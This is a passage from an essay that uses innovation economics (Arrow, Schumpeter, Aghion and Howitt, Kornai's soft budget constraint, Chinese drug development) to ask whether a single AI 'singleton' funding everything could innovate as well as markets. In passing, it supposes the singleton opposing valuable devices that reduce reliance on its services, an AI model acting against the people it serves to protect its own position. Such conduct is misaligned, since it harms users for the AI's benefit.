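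Which uses catch on may depend on small accidents, such as whether the plumber's colleague finds the first recording funny or useful. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025) describes legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that AI will struggle to predict systems whose parts influence one another. Sunstein also doubts that AI will soon predict a coin flip, but that is less of a problem for a planner, which often needs only the odds. The singleton may not know even the odds for the recorder's uses, because it has not thought of plumbers using it.

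A singleton's forecasts could also be self-fulfilling. If it produced only what it expected people to like, they would grow up with those things and probably come to like many of them, which would make its forecasts look very accurate.

A defender of simulation can answer that a good enough model would include the plumber, the cook and their changing tastes. Such a model might be possible, but it would have to contain something very close to real people making choices and surprising one another, so the rivalry would still take place inside the computer. If the simulated people were conscious, some of them would also experience the thirty-nine failures.

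A better answer is that the singleton could give 1,000 recorders to people in a real town and watch how they use them. Some facts appear only when people act, and a trial like this could reveal them without competing firms. In my example, the singleton would probably find the plumber. This is the best argument for a planner without rivals, and it shows that discovery depends more on real trials than on rivalry itself.

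But someone has to decide which trials to run. With a forecast of 2 per cent, the recorder would rank below thousands of other gadgets, most of which would deserve their low rank. An inventor with her own budget could try it without persuading the singleton first. Current prices cannot show whether an industry that does not exist would be worth building, and Lange thought that the television example therefore supported planning. But private investors who face the same uncertainty can bet on different answers. A singleton could do something similar by funding ideas that its own forecasts ranked low, or by giving many people resources and letting them choose.

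Independent trials can also do harm. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) points out that innovation with unpredictable consequences is not always good for society. An employer might use the recorder to check whether staff had been drinking, or a stalker might use it to train a dog. Simulation could be very useful here, because the singleton could look for serious dangers before anyone sold a recorder. But it would have to ignore minor ones, because a planner that stopped every product with a foreseeable misuse would have stopped the camera.

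## How much competition produces the most innovation

Economists have long disagreed about whether more competition means more innovation, so a singleton that wanted independent trials might not do best by allowing as many rivals as possible. In 1942 Joseph Schumpeter argued that large firms with market power had done more to raise living standards than small firms in close competition. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, quotes his remark that the trail of progress leads "precisely to the doors of the large concerns".

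Schumpeter argued that a firm recovers the cost of its research only if it can charge more than its production cost for a while after it succeeds. If rivals copy the new product at once, the price falls and the firm makes a loss. A perfectly competitive market may therefore use existing methods well but develop few better ones. Schumpeter saw market power as a temporary reward and did not defend entrenched monopolies. He also thought that large firms could finance research more easily, though Shapiro points out that venture capital has made this advantage less important.

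### What an invention is worth to a monopolist

The economist Kenneth Arrow reached a different conclusion twenty years later. His *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) compared what the same invention would earn for a secure monopolist and for an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry.

Suppose customers buy 100 − P kettles when the price is P, and an invention cuts the cost of making a kettle from 60 to 50. Before the invention, a monopolist does best by selling 20 kettles at 80 each, for a profit of 400. Afterwards it does best by selling 25 at 75 each, for a profit of 625, so the invention is worth 225 to it.

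In a competitive industry, many firms sell kettles at their cost of 60, and customers buy 40 kettles. The inventor can charge these firms a royalty of up to 10 per kettle, since they would go back to the old method if she asked for more, so she earns up to 400. Society would gain 450 if every firm used the invention for free and the price fell to 50. The 40 existing sales would each cost 10 less to make, which saves 400, and ten more people would buy kettles, which adds a benefit of 50.

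If the research costs 300, the inventor will do it and the monopolist will not. If it costs 420, neither will, although society would gain 30. The monopolist gains less from the invention because its new profit partly replaces the 400 it already earns, which the economist Jean Tirole later named the replacement effect. The effect is proportionally largest for small improvements. If the invention cut the production cost to 10, it would be worth 1,625 to the monopolist and 2,025 to the inventor, so the monopolist's incentive would be only a fifth smaller.

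Arrow's ranking applies to cheaper ways of making an existing product. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that the ranking can reverse for a new product that competes with an old one. One reason is that a monopolist selling both can set their prices together, whereas a newcomer has to compete with the old product for customers.

### What a singleton would escape

A singleton that cared about social benefit would value the kettle invention at 450. The replacement effect would not apply to it, because it would have no profit to protect. It could fund any research that cost less than 450 and give the results away, which neither the monopolist nor the inventor would do. Arrow likewise concluded that the best use of resources would require research to be financed by a government or some other body that does not depend on profit and loss. Research teams would also learn more from one another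 if none had to keep secrets or charge for patents.

This advantage depends on what the singleton wants. If it financed itself from the profits of a kettle monopoly, the invention would again be worth only 225 to it. It may also want to protect things other than profit. For example, it could oppose a device that let people manage without its services, even if the device were very valuable to them.

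Even a benevolent singleton would have to decide how much to spend on research and make sure that researchers spend it well, and Arrow left both problems open. Calculating the figure of 450 requires already knowing the demand for kettles and the size of the saving. Arrow thought the best one could do was estimate future returns from past ones. He recommended starting with a wide variety of studies and gradually dropping the less promising ones, but he also cited the economist Charles Hitch's argument that governments are biased against risky projects and centralise too much.

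Hitch gave an example in a comment published with Arrow's paper. Before the Second World War, aircraft companies built prototypes at their own expense, and the US Army Air Corps tested them and gave the winner a production contract. By the time Hitch wrote, the Air Force usually chose between drawings, because developing a new aircraft or missile could cost as much as $2 billion. Companies had a reason to promise too much, and the Air Force tended to favour the most optimistic promise. The winner then developed its design without a rival. A singleton could make the same mistakes in buying an invention, even if it had chosen exactly the right invention to buy.

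### Escaping competition

Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt have done the most to combine Schumpeter's and Arrow's arguments into one theory. They shared half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics "for the theory of sustained growth through creative destruction" (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Press release*, 2025). The other half went to Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who has linked Europe's political fragmentation to its inventiveness.

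Creative destruction is the process in which better products drive out older ones and the firms that make them. Aghion and Howitt's 1992 model shows how the prospect of creative destruction affects research. Suppose a firm's product earns 10 a year and the interest rate is 5 per cent. By the formula in the Nobel Prize (2025) background paper, the firm is worth 210 if nobody can displace it, 105 if it has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing everything to a better product, and 52.5 if that chance is 15 per cent. A firm that expects a rival to overtake it soon therefore has less reason to innovate, much as Schumpeter argued.

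Several studies in the 1990s nevertheless found more innovation where competition was stronger. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) explained this with a model in which existing firms innovate, whereas outsiders make every innovation in the 1992 model. An outsider has no existing profit to lose, so it considers only the profit it would earn after innovating. An existing firm compares that profit with what it already earns.

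In the model, each industry has two firms, and an innovation moves a firm's technology forward one step. The gap never exceeds one step, because whenever the leader advances, the laggard copies the leader's previous method. An industry is therefore either level, with two equally advanced firms, or uneven, with a leader and a laggard that earns nothing. Level firms each earn half of a leader's profit if they collude perfectly and nothing if they fight a price war. The measure of competition is the share of a leader's profit that a level firm would gain by moving ahead, which runs from 0.5 under perfect collusion to 1 in a price war.

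More competition makes firms that are level with their rivals do more research, because moving ahead lets them escape price competition. It makes laggards do less, because they would face it if they caught up. If Δ is the degree of competition, π is a leader's profit and h is the rate at which laggards catch up by copying alone, each level firm innovates at a rate of n = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h. A laggard's research adds √(h² + n² + 2π) − h − n to its catch-up rate.

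Competition also changes how many industries have level firms. When competition is weak, level firms do little to pull ahead of each other and laggards catch up quickly, so more industries are level. Extra competition encourages innovation in these industries. When competition is already fierce, one firm soon pulls ahead and laggards are slow to catch up, so more industries are uneven, and extra competition discourages their laggards from innovating.

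Suppose that each innovation doubles output per worker, which makes a leader's profit half of the industry's sales, and that h is 0.3. The formulas then give these results, with catching up by copying included in the total:

| Competition | Level firm's rate | Laggard's rate from research | Level industries | Total innovation rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 (perfect collusion) | 0.47 | 0.38 | 42% | 0.785 |
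| 0.725 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 33% | 0.804 |
| 1 (price war) | 0.74 | 0.24 | 27% | 0.790 |

As competition increases, total innovation rises and then falls, which economists call an inverted U. But it changes by only about 2 per cent, because the gains in level industries nearly cancel the losses in uneven ones. The peak also depends on h, which measures how easily laggards can copy. More competition always reduces innovation if they cannot copy at all, and always increases it if h is 1.

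### The British evidence

Aghion and colleagues tested the model on data from 1973 to 1994 for 311 London-listed firms in 17 industries. They measured innovation by the average number of US patents per firm in each industry, giving more weight to patents that were cited often by later patents. They measured competition as 1 minus the average profit margin, after subtracting the cost of capital. In an industry that scores 0.95, firms keep about 5 pence of every pound of sales as profit.

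Some industries patent more than others for reasons unrelated to competition, so the analysis allowed for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected all of them in a given year. A harder problem is that innovation can itself reduce competition, as when a firm with a good patent drives out its rivals. Aghion and colleagues therefore used policy changes that had little obvious connection with innovation: the privatisations under Margaret Thatcher, the European single market, and remedies that the Monopolies and Mergers Commission imposed in industries such as brewing and telecoms. These reforms affected industries at different times, which helped to separate the effect of competition from the effects of other changes.

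Patents rose with competition up to a point and then fell. The estimated peak was at a competition index of about 0.947, or 0.940 after accounting for the policy changes, which corresponds to a profit margin of 5 or 6 per cent. On the first estimate, an industry with a 10 per cent margin would produce about 36 per cent fewer patents than one at the peak, while an industry with a margin two percentage points from the peak would produce about 8 per cent fewer. The median industry was close to the peak, at 0.95.

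Two other predictions fitted the data. Technological gaps between firms were wider in more competitive industries, and the inverted U was steeper in industries where firms were closer in technology. When Aghion and colleagues measured innovation by research spending instead, using a much smaller sample, they found the same shape, but it was not statistically significant.

### What later tests found

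The original analysis of the British data used a quadratic curve, which has to fall after it peaks. After the Nobel announcement, the statistician Andrew Gelman reanalysed the data in *Reconsidering of “Competition and Innovation”* (2025), using a curve that could level off instead. He still found a probability of more than 99 per cent that the curve rose and then fell. However, both analyses assume that the curve has the same shape in every industry, and Gelman found that the result was sensitive to this assumption.

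Gelman also doubts that patents and profit margins are good measures of innovation and competition. In a blog post, *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025), he was baffled by some patterns in the data, such as the large number of patents in furniture.

In an earlier challenge, *Innovation & Competition in a Memory Process* (Correa, 2011) argued that the policy changes meant to isolate the effect of competition were themselves related to innovation. Correa also found a break in the British data in the early 1980s, and no significant relationship between competition and innovation from 1983 onwards. One possible reason is that an American appeals court established in 1982 made patents easier to get. If so, part of the original curve may reflect a change in the value of patents.

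Two versions of the same paper, *Competition and Innovation*, reached conflicting results for American firms. The working paper (Hashmi 2011), which covered 7,789 listed manufacturers, reported that more competition went with more innovation. Hashmi explained the difference from Britain by assuming that American firms were closer together in technology. The published version (Hashmi 2013) used exchange rates to isolate changes in competition and found a mildly negative relationship. This time Hashmi assumed that British firms were closer together, and found support for that in the data. Because the theory can be fitted to either result afterwards, it gives little help to an overseer who has to choose a policy beforehand.

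*Competition & Innovation* (Correa and Ornaghi, 2014) found faster technological progress in more competitive American industries, whether measured by patents or productivity. *Competition Laws and Corporate Innovation*, which covers firms in 68 countries from 1991 to 2015, associates stricter competition laws with more patents, and with patents that are cited more often. Countries with strict competition laws probably differ in other ways too, so the laws may not explain the whole difference. Still, most of the later evidence suggests that competition increases innovation, and the claim that too much competition reduces it has weaker support.

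### Contestable markets

Shapiro argues that Schumpeter's and Arrow's views were largely compatible. Schumpeter wanted successful innovators to have market power for a time, while Arrow objected to monopolists who were safe from newcomers. Arrow wrote that a temporary monopoly should count as closer to competition if other innovators could still enter.

Shapiro's main principle is contestability, meaning that a firm can win or protect profitable sales by offering customers better value. His second is that innovators must keep enough of the benefit of their innovations, so instant copying is harmful. His third is that combining complementary skills and assets can make firms better at innovating. None of these principles depends directly on the number of firms in the market.

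The kettle example shows how much contestability can matter. The secure monopolist gained 225 from the invention. Now suppose that an outsider will make the same invention if the monopolist doesn't, and will undercut it. The monopolist will earn 625 if it invents first and nothing otherwise, so its stake is 625, even though it is still the only firm selling kettles. Because 400 of that is existing profit it wants to defend, the threat could make it spend more on the race than the 450 the invention is worth to society.

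Shapiro applies the principle to a merger between Genzyme and Novazyme, the only two companies developing enzyme treatments for Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder. The US Federal Trade Commission decided in 2004 not to challenge the merger. The commission's chairman, Timothy Muris, pointed out that economists had found no general causal relationship between competition and innovation. Shapiro accepts this but thinks it was the wrong test. He argues that when two firms are the only ones pursuing a line of research, regulators should presume that a merger will reduce innovation unless there is good evidence that it will help. An overseer could apply that rule without knowing how innovation generally varies with competition.

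### Whether an overseer could aim for the peak

A singleton would have far more data than a competition regulator, so it might hope to find the peak in each industry and hold competition there. It could not simply reuse the British figure for the peak. In Hashmi's working paper, American industries average 0.76 on the competition measure. On the British curve, an industry with that score would produce less than a thousandth of the patents it would at the peak, but the actual American average was 5.5 weighted patents per firm, against 6.7 in Britain.

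The overseer should not expect innovation to peak at the same level of competition in every industry. The 2005 model implies that the peak comes at a higher level of competition where firms are closer together in technology. Firms in the same industry may also react differently. The BBVA Foundation quotes Aghion as saying that more advanced firms respond better to competition and that less advanced ones may respond badly. The British study had about 21 yearly observations per industry. The overseer would need far more evidence than that to estimate a separate curve for each industry, and the technology might change before it had collected enough.

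The overseer could get better data by experimenting, for example by easing entry in some regions and not in others. But it could not reach the peak by ordering every firm to earn a margin of 5 per cent. In the model, firms do research because a leader earns much more than a firm level with its rival, and a fixed margin would remove that difference. The overseer could instead allow or forbid collusion, change the length of patents, or make copying easier. Each of these could change both the industry's level of competition and the level at which innovation peaks. If the overseer helped laggards to copy, for instance, firms would be level in more industries, but leaders would keep their profits for less time.

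The overseer may not need to set the level of competition precisely. The British curve is fairly flat near its peak, and so is the total in the worked example. An overseer could get much of the benefit by preventing secure monopolies, admitting newcomers, and letting innovators profit for a while before others copy them. It would have to admit newcomers even when their products threatened firms it favoured or ran. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences warns that established companies and interest groups will block innovation if nobody manages the conflicts it creates. Under a singleton, these groups would need to persuade only one authority to block it.

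These models also leave out much of what Hayek meant by discovery. Firms in the 2005 model choose how much effort to put into innovation, but they can only move along a single path on which every step is an improvement. Patent counts have a similar weakness because they can rise when firms refine familiar products, which is one reason to look also at breakthroughs, as the economist János Kornai did. A singleton that kept the camera industry at the level of competition where innovation peaks might get excellent cameras every year but never discover demand for a new kind of product, such as a device that records smells.

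## Why a single funder struggles to let failures fail

Finding a new kind of product requires starting many projects and closing most of them. A singleton may find it hard to close them, even though it answers to nobody. Socialist states, which were almost the only source of money in their economies, found it very hard. They gave loss-making state enterprises subsidies, new credit or higher official prices, and managers learned to expect this and gave little thought to profit.

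Around 1980, János Kornai described enterprises that expected to be rescued when they ran out of money, and he called this the soft budget constraint. Under a hard budget constraint, a manager who runs out of money expects to close. *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001) lists the two features Kornai stressed: officials renegotiated an enterprise's finances after its plan had failed, and the enterprise had a close administrative relationship with those officials. Governments rescue enterprises partly because they fear unemployment and unrest. But *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed that a funder who cared only about profit could also end up rescuing failures.

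### Rescues that make sense one at a time

Suppose there are two kinds of project. A good one costs 1, takes a year and returns 1.5. A poor one has returned nothing after a year and needs another 1 to finish, after which it returns 1.4, net of the cost of supervising it. Each team knows which kind it has, but the funder finds out only after spending the first 1.

A poor project costs 2 in total and loses 0.6, so the funder would never knowingly start one. But by the end of the first year, it has already spent 1 that it can't recover. Spending another 1 brings back 1.4, a gain of 0.4, so the funder continues. The team keeps none of the money, but it gains reputation, experience and perks if it finishes. If it were stopped, it would be worse off than if it had never applied. The team applies because it expects the funder to let it finish.

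If poor teams believed the funder would close their projects, they would stay away and it would never have to close any. But they know closing a project would leave the funder 0.4 worse off. A contract does not solve this commitment problem, because both sides would later agree to cancel it. Threatening to punish the team may not work either if the funder needs the team to finish the job. The funder could offer poor teams a fee to withdraw before they spend anything, but hopeless teams might then apply just to collect it.

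If 60 of 100 teams have good projects, the funder gains 30 on those and loses 24 on the others, for a net gain of 6. If only the good teams had applied, it would have gained 30. With fewer than about 55 good teams in 100, it would lose money overall, so it would do better to fund nobody.

Now suppose two funders have 1 each. The first has nothing left after a year, so a poor team has to ask the second for the rest. The two funders could still agree to share the proceeds, but the first would then have less reason to supervise the project.

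Suppose a finished poor project sells for 2.5 if it works and for nothing if it doesn't. Careful supervision costs 0.6 and raises its chance of working from 36 to 80 per cent. A sole funder supervises carefully, because that makes the project worth 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 instead of 0.9. With two funders, the second cannot see how well the first supervises. If the second trusts the first to be careful, it will lend 1 in return for 1.25 from a successful sale, leaving the other 1.25 for the first. The first funder then earns 0.8 × 1.25 − 0.6 = 0.4 from careful supervision and 0.36 × 1.25 = 0.45 from neglect. The second funder expects neglect and refuses to lend, because even the whole proceeds would then average only 0.9, less than the 1 it lent. Poor teams expect this refusal and don't apply.

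The divided system does better here because its funders have less money and less information than a single treasury would. Dewatripont and Maskin call this perspective "quite 'un-Hayekian'", because Hayek thought the centre had too little information. The centre they describe shares information well but is "too liquid" to refuse anyone, because it can always find or print the money for a rescue.

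In a fuller version of the model, with many investors, competition leads to the right size of funder. When small funders can deter weak teams, they can offer good teams better terms and drive out large funders. When even small funders would finish weak projects, large funders win because they supervise better. A singleton would have to choose the size of its funds without this competition.

### When the funder is kind

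Dewatripont and Maskin point out that rescues become more common if a central planner maximises everyone's welfare instead of its own profit, as economists often assume. Suppose a project has already used one unit of funding, and finishing it would take a second unit and return only 0.8. A funder who cared only about profit would stop. If finishing is also worth 0.3 to the team, a funder who cares about everyone's welfare counts a benefit of 1.1 and continues. The project then costs 2 in total and produces benefits worth 1.1. Maskin and Xu add that a government that also values the jobs a project provides has even more reason to continue.

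A singleton could guarantee an income to people whose projects close. This would weaken the case for rescuing failing projects out of kindness, but it could also stop the prospect of closure from deterring weak teams. In the model, that prospect deters them only because a team that fails ends up worse off than one that never applied. To preserve that difference, the income would have to go to everybody, including people who had never run a project.

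Sharing power with the teams doesn't help either. Maskin and Xu describe a model by the economist Li in which a publicly owned bank and the enterprise decide jointly whether to continue. If either can insist on continuing, the enterprise gets rescued even when the second unit of spending would lose money. A world republic that let project teams vote on their own closure could have the same problem.

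A government that cares about the public can also be exploited. In a model by Segal, which Maskin and Xu also survey, a monopolist can modernise for free but may choose not to. Suppose a water company would earn 10 if it modernised and lose 5 if it didn't, but society would gain 40 from the water even then. The government will pay to keep the company running. If the company can bargain for half of the 40, it gets 20, which leaves it with 15 after its loss, more than the 10 it would earn by modernising.

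### Rival producers with one treasury

Making state enterprises compete for customers solves this problem in Segal's model, provided there are enough of them. If there are twenty water companies and society needs only four, one that failed to modernise would have at most a one in sixteen chance of being rescued, so it would do better to modernise.

Competition for customers does not solve the problem of half-finished projects when one treasury funds every firm. Suppose four battery makers borrow from the same treasury, and one has a half-built factory that should never have been started. Its rivals may have reduced what the factory can earn, but if finishing it would still earn more than the remaining cost, the treasury gains by paying. Maskin and Xu conclude that product-market competition among state firms will not harden their budgets as long as financing stays centralised, and that the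 market socialism of Lange and Lerner would therefore fail.

The singleton would have to divide up the funding as well as the production. It might create fifty research funds with separate budgets and managers. But if a fund that ran out of money could ask the singleton for more, the soft budget problem would only move up to the funds. Market economies already have this problem, because central banks and governments may rescue private lenders. The authorities rescued 73 of the 104 failing banks in a sample that Maskin and Xu cite from Goodhart and Schoenmaker.

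Lenders can also learn to exploit a rescuer. In one model by Berglöf and Roland, a bank with many bad loans keeps lending to the borrowers because the government will pay most of the cost. Mitchell instead describes a bank that renews bad loans because it expects other banks to do the same, and the government cannot let all of them fail at once. Similarly, each of fifty research funds might refuse to rescue a doomed project if it were acting alone, but rescue it if it expected a general bailout.

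The funder could also hand budgets to regional governments. Qian and Roland argue that competition for investment makes such governments less willing to bail out failing firms.

### Choosing before and choosing after

A funder who cannot close poor projects has a strong reason to avoid starting them. Qian and Xu used this to explain why centrally planned economies innovated so badly. Their model, as Maskin and Xu summarise it, has a research stage, a development stage, and a further stage that only expensive projects need. Innovators learn whether a project will be cheap or expensive only during the research stage.

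Suppose research costs 1, development costs 4 and a finished project is worth 8 on average. A cheap project needs only these two stages and gains 3. An expensive one needs a further stage costing 5, so it loses 2 overall. But after the first 5 is spent, spending another 5 to get 8 looks worthwhile, so a single funder finishes the project. If the money comes from several investors who will not pay for the last stage, the innovator gives up after the research and the loss is only 1.

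Being unable to stop failing projects affects which projects a funder starts. A single funder breaks even if 40 per cent of projects turn out to be cheap, while a market, whose investors can stop, breaks even at 25 per cent. If the figure in a field is 30 per cent, the field is worth exploring for the market but not for the single funder. Even if the single funder judges the odds correctly, it turns the field down because failures there would cost it too much.

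Such a funder relies instead on committees and expert reviews before work begins. These take time and work well only where people already understand the science. Maskin and Xu contrast Soviet aerospace, where the physical principles were well known from the start, with Soviet computing, which began when the science was young. The planned economy did reasonably well in aerospace and badly in computing. That fits Qian and Xu's model, although aerospace also had the military's attention.

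Qian argued that shortages might give central planners a cruder way to discourage poor projects, because a rescued manager gains little from new money if there is nothing to buy with it. Consumers might even be better off with some empty shelves than with poor projects bidding against them for supplies.

A better method is to have several financiers who know different things. Huang and Xu worked out how this makes a rescue difficult even when it would be worthwhile. *Disruptive innovation and R&D ownership structures*, which Xu later co-wrote, gives the example of a gene therapy for heart disease, financed jointly by a drug company that knows the demand and a venture capitalist who knows the cost of the technique. When the project gets into trouble, the financiers can save it either by aiming it at fewer diseases or by combining it with older treatments.

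The right plan for rescuing the project depends on what the venture capitalist and the drug company each know. In the paper's example, a rescue costs 109, and the right plan returns 110 while the wrong one returns 80. If the two financiers guess, with a 70 per cent chance of being right, they can expect 101, so they would rather close the project. They could do better by sharing their information, but their interests conflict. The stronger the demand, the more the drug company favours the plan that is worse for the two of them together, so the venture capitalist cannot trust what it says about demand. A single owner would know both facts, choose the right plan and go ahead with the rescue, so teams with bad projects would expect to be saved.

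### Breakthroughs and new drugs

The best-known evidence on planned economies is Kornai's list of breakthroughs. In *Innovation and dynamism*, Kornai (2010) claimed that capitalism produced every revolutionary new product for civilian use, and that the socialist system at most developed new military products. According to *Disruptive innovation and R&D ownership structures*, the list has 87 examples from the century that began with the Soviet Union's founding, and none came from the Soviet economy.

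This result is too lopsided to be luck. If socialist economies had even a one in ten chance of producing each item, they would have had about a one in 10,000 chance of producing none of the 87. But Kornai chose the items, and soft budgets are only one possible explanation. He also pointed to the small rewards for successful innovators, weak competition and the scarcity of parallel experiments. The exception for military products matters too, because the Soviet state did have outside rivals there.

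The drug paper was an attempt to test the theory more directly. Drugs suit this because more than 88 per cent of those that enter clinical trials fail, so a company's results depend heavily on what it does with failures. The paper covers 271 firms that between 1998 and 2018 won American approval for at least one new molecular entity, a drug not derived from an existing substance. For each year, it counts the research alliances a firm had made with other companies five to ten years earlier. The average was about 27 in years when a firm won an approval and 6 in other years.

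With allowance for lasting differences between firms, ten more alliances went with about 17 per cent more new drugs. Among listed firms, after also allowing for size, profitability and research spending, the figure was about 6 per cent. (The paper reads the first result as 0.16 extra drugs per firm each year, but the average is only 0.11, and the coefficient measures a proportional change.)

The results only weakly support Huang and Xu's theory. Every firm in the sample had succeeded at least once, and a company with promising drugs may find partners more easily. More importantly, the paper did not measure whether alliances led companies to close bad projects sooner. Alliances might instead help by giving a company more ideas to choose from.

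### What China's drug industry has changed

The drug paper also reported that no firm from China or any other current or former socialist economy had discovered one of these drugs during the period. It presented this as a sign that state ownership cannot replicate hard budgets. The claim about China is now out of date. *The Rise of Drug Innovation in China*, by Vokinger, Li and Wouters, reports that the United States and Europe have approved more than ten Chinese-made drugs since 2019. One of them, zanubrutinib, was safer and more effective than an established treatment for a form of leukaemia in trials comparing the two directly.

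The number of drugs approved in China before anywhere else rose from 9 in 2018 to 45 in 2024, and Chinese manufacturers developed 40 of those 45. *The Changing Landscape of Global Biopharmaceutical Leadership, 2004–2024* reports that China's share of the world's first drug launches rose from 3.3 per cent in 2004 to 28.7 per cent in 2024. Growth continued in 2025, when China approved 76 innovative drugs, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's drug regulator clears wave of home-grown innovative medicines amid biotech boom* (2026).

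China is further behind on drugs that work in a new way. Friends of Cancer Research's *New Analysis Shows China Has Outpaced the U.S.* counts 94 new cancer drugs approved in China from 2020 to 2025 and 87 in the United States. But *Study: China outpaces the US in cancer approvals* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the American regulator was the first in the world to approve 30 drugs of a new class, while the Chinese regulator was the first to approve 6, none of which the American regulator has approved yet. *China's Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Moody, Dall and Tatake) found that only 8 per cent of the 237 drugs that Chinese companies got approved from 2015 to 2025 were approved abroad, compared with 88 per cent for American companies.

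Approvals reflect research done many years earlier, so these figures may understate what Chinese firms can do now. *Making the FDA Great Again Requires Rebuilding America's Scientific Infrastructure* reports that China's share of early-stage drug development rose from 8 per cent to more than 32 per cent in a decade, while the American share fell from 48 to 37 per cent.

Whether this contradicts the theory depends on who paid, and much of the money came from independent investors. PharmaVoice describes how changes to listing rules in 2018 made it easier for Chinese biotech companies to raise money. Venture investment in the sector reached $15.7 billion in 2021, then fell to $4.2 billion in 2024, and CKGSB's *From copycats to cutting edge* explains that many firms turned to selling foreign companies the rights to their drugs. The South China Morning Post puts such deals at $135.7 billion for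 2025 and $60 billion for the first quarter of 2026. A foreign company can turn down a weak drug without worrying about the officials who backed it.

The state was heavily involved too. An investor quoted in KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy* says that state-backed investors' share of the money in China's yuan venture funds rose from 20 to 41 per cent between 2014 and 2023. *The Future of U.S.–China Biotechnology Competition* (2025), by the US biotechnology commission NSCEB, attributes China's rise partly to government investment funds and clinical trial reforms. A country can evidently invent good drugs with plenty of state money, at least when other financiers are present. But we can learn little from China about a world in which every financier depends on the same treasury, and a singleton would have no foreign companies to sell to.

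### Whether a superintelligence would do better

If a superintelligence could recognise poor projects before it paid for them, that would solve the problem in Dewatripont and Maskin's model, where the problem arises because the funder doesn't know at the start which projects are poor. Better screening should help a great deal in fields like aerospace, where the principles are known, and least with inventions like the smell recorder, whose uses nobody could list in advance.

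Intelligence would also make the funder better at turning failing projects into modest successes, which might attract more poor projects than a less capable funder would. In the example, a poor team doesn't apply if the second unit of spending on its project would return less than 1, because the funder wouldn't rescue it. If better supervision raises the return to 1.4, the rescue becomes worthwhile and poor teams apply, even though their projects aren't worth starting unless the return exceeds 2.

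Knowing more can have a similar effect. Maskin and Xu describe a model by Faure-Grimaud in which a stock market gives accurate early warning that a firm's project will fail. The regulator uses the warning to step in and save it, so the manager stops making an effort. Schmidt likewise argued that a government may need to know less about a firm's costs before it can refuse a subsidy, and that selling the firm is one way to arrange this. A singleton that monitored every laboratory would know exactly when to help, and the laboratories would know that it knew. (The problem is close to that of selective intervention, which large firms also face.)

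A more promising reply is that the singleton could bind itself. Dewatripont and Maskin assume that the funder can always renegotiate, as people usually can, so their model doesn't rule this out. An AI might be built with a firm rule against paying for the same project twice, and might not want to break it even when a rescue would gain 0.4. If teams could verify this, those with poor projects would stay away.

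But such a rule would be hard to write. A team that had run out of money could apply again with a new name and a slightly different plan, and somebody would have to decide whether it was the same project. The rule would also close a vaccine project that needed one more month during an epidemic. An exception for emergencies would solve that, but then every failing team would try to claim an emergency. The people who built the AI would probably also want the power to correct a bad rule, and failing teams would appeal to them instead.

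The singleton could try to commit itself less directly, by giving fixed sums to many independent funds and refusing ever to add to them. To copy Huang and Xu's arrangement, it would also have to let the funds keep secrets from one another and from the singleton. If it could read both financiers' records in the gene therapy example, it would see which plan was right and could pay for the rescue on its own. It would therefore have to give up information it could easily collect, and convince everybody that it had done so.

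A reputation for strictness might do much to deter poor projects without any special design. Dewatripont and Maskin's funder deals with only one round of projects, whereas a singleton might expect to fund projects for thousands of years. It loses 0.4 today by refusing a rescue, but gains overall if the refusal deters even one poor team that would have lost it 0.6 later, so a patient funder has a good reason to be strict. This seems the strongest answer to the model. It works best when the cases are alike and the refusals are public. With unusual projects, the singleton can more easily persuade itself that this rescue is different, and other teams cannot easily tell whether it has become lenient.

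The singleton may also have better uses for the money. In another model by Berglöf and Roland, a bank stops rescuing bad projects if it expects to gain more from new ones. With the earlier figures, a second unit spent on a poor project gains 0.4 and a unit spent on a good new project gains 0.5, so a funder with a limited budget would drop the poor one. But if half of all new applicants were poor and expected rescues, an average new project would lose 0.05, and the rescue would be the better choice. Strict funding and soft funding can therefore both be self-sustaining, because a funder's reputation for rescuing projects affects who applies.

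A superintelligence would probably have a long queue of good ideas, which would give it a reason to stop funding failing projects. But it might also be rich enough to fund new projects and rescue failing ones, so to stay strict it would have to treat its budget as limited even when it wasn't. Engineers and laboratory space might still be scarce enough to force some choices.

Some softness may even be useful. Maskin and Xu describe a model by Bai and Wang in which the centre pays an agent to screen projects but cannot see how carefully the agent screens them. If the centre makes the agent launch some unscreened projects and finish some unprofitable ones, the lower returns hurt a lazy agent more than a careful one, which gives the agent a reason to be careful. This justifies a few rescues chosen in advance, but it depends on the agent being risk-averse, which an AI agent might not be.

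### Projects that need patience

Hard budgets also have a serious drawback, which Dewatripont and Maskin found by adding a third kind of project to their model. This excellent but slow project takes two years and costs 2, like a poor project, but it returns 3, for a gain of 1. Only capable teams can run one, and they can choose a quick project that gains 0.5 instead. At the end of the first year, an excellent slow project looks exactly like a poor one.

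Small funders assume that an unfinished project is probably poor and refuse to keep funding it. Capable teams expect this and choose quick projects, which confirms the funders' assumption. Suppose that 90 of 100 teams are capable. Small funders then gain 45 in total. A large, patient funder would gain 90 on the slow projects. With so few poor projects, it would not be worthwhile to supervise every unfinished one carefully, so the funder would lose 1.1 on each of the ten poor ones and be left with 79.

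The patient funder loses its advantage when capable teams are less common. If 60 in 100 teams are capable, it would gain only 16, compared with 30 for small funders. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that their two outcomes roughly resemble finance at the time, when German and Japanese banks backed companies for long periods and British and American investors wanted quicker results. They did not test this comparison.

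Patience could be an advantage for a singleton, which could fund research that no private investor would wait for. It might try to combine patience with discipline by putting most of its money into small funds with strict limits and keeping one patient fund for slow projects. But the weak teams would then all apply to the patient fund, which would cover its costs only if at least 53 of every 100 applicants were capable.

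## What internal markets in firms and public services show

A singleton that split its money among many independent funds would also have to leave them alone afterwards. Large companies and public services have tried something similar by making their own teams, divisions or hospitals compete. Their overseers are far weaker than a singleton, and the companies still face outside rivals, but these are some of the best-documented examples of managed competition.

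### Why a large firm cannot simply copy the market

The economist Oliver Williamson asked why a large firm cannot do everything a collection of small firms can do, and more. It could run each division like a separate company and intervene only when that would bring a gain. It would then do at least as well as the small firms, and sometimes better, so firms should have no reason to stop growing.

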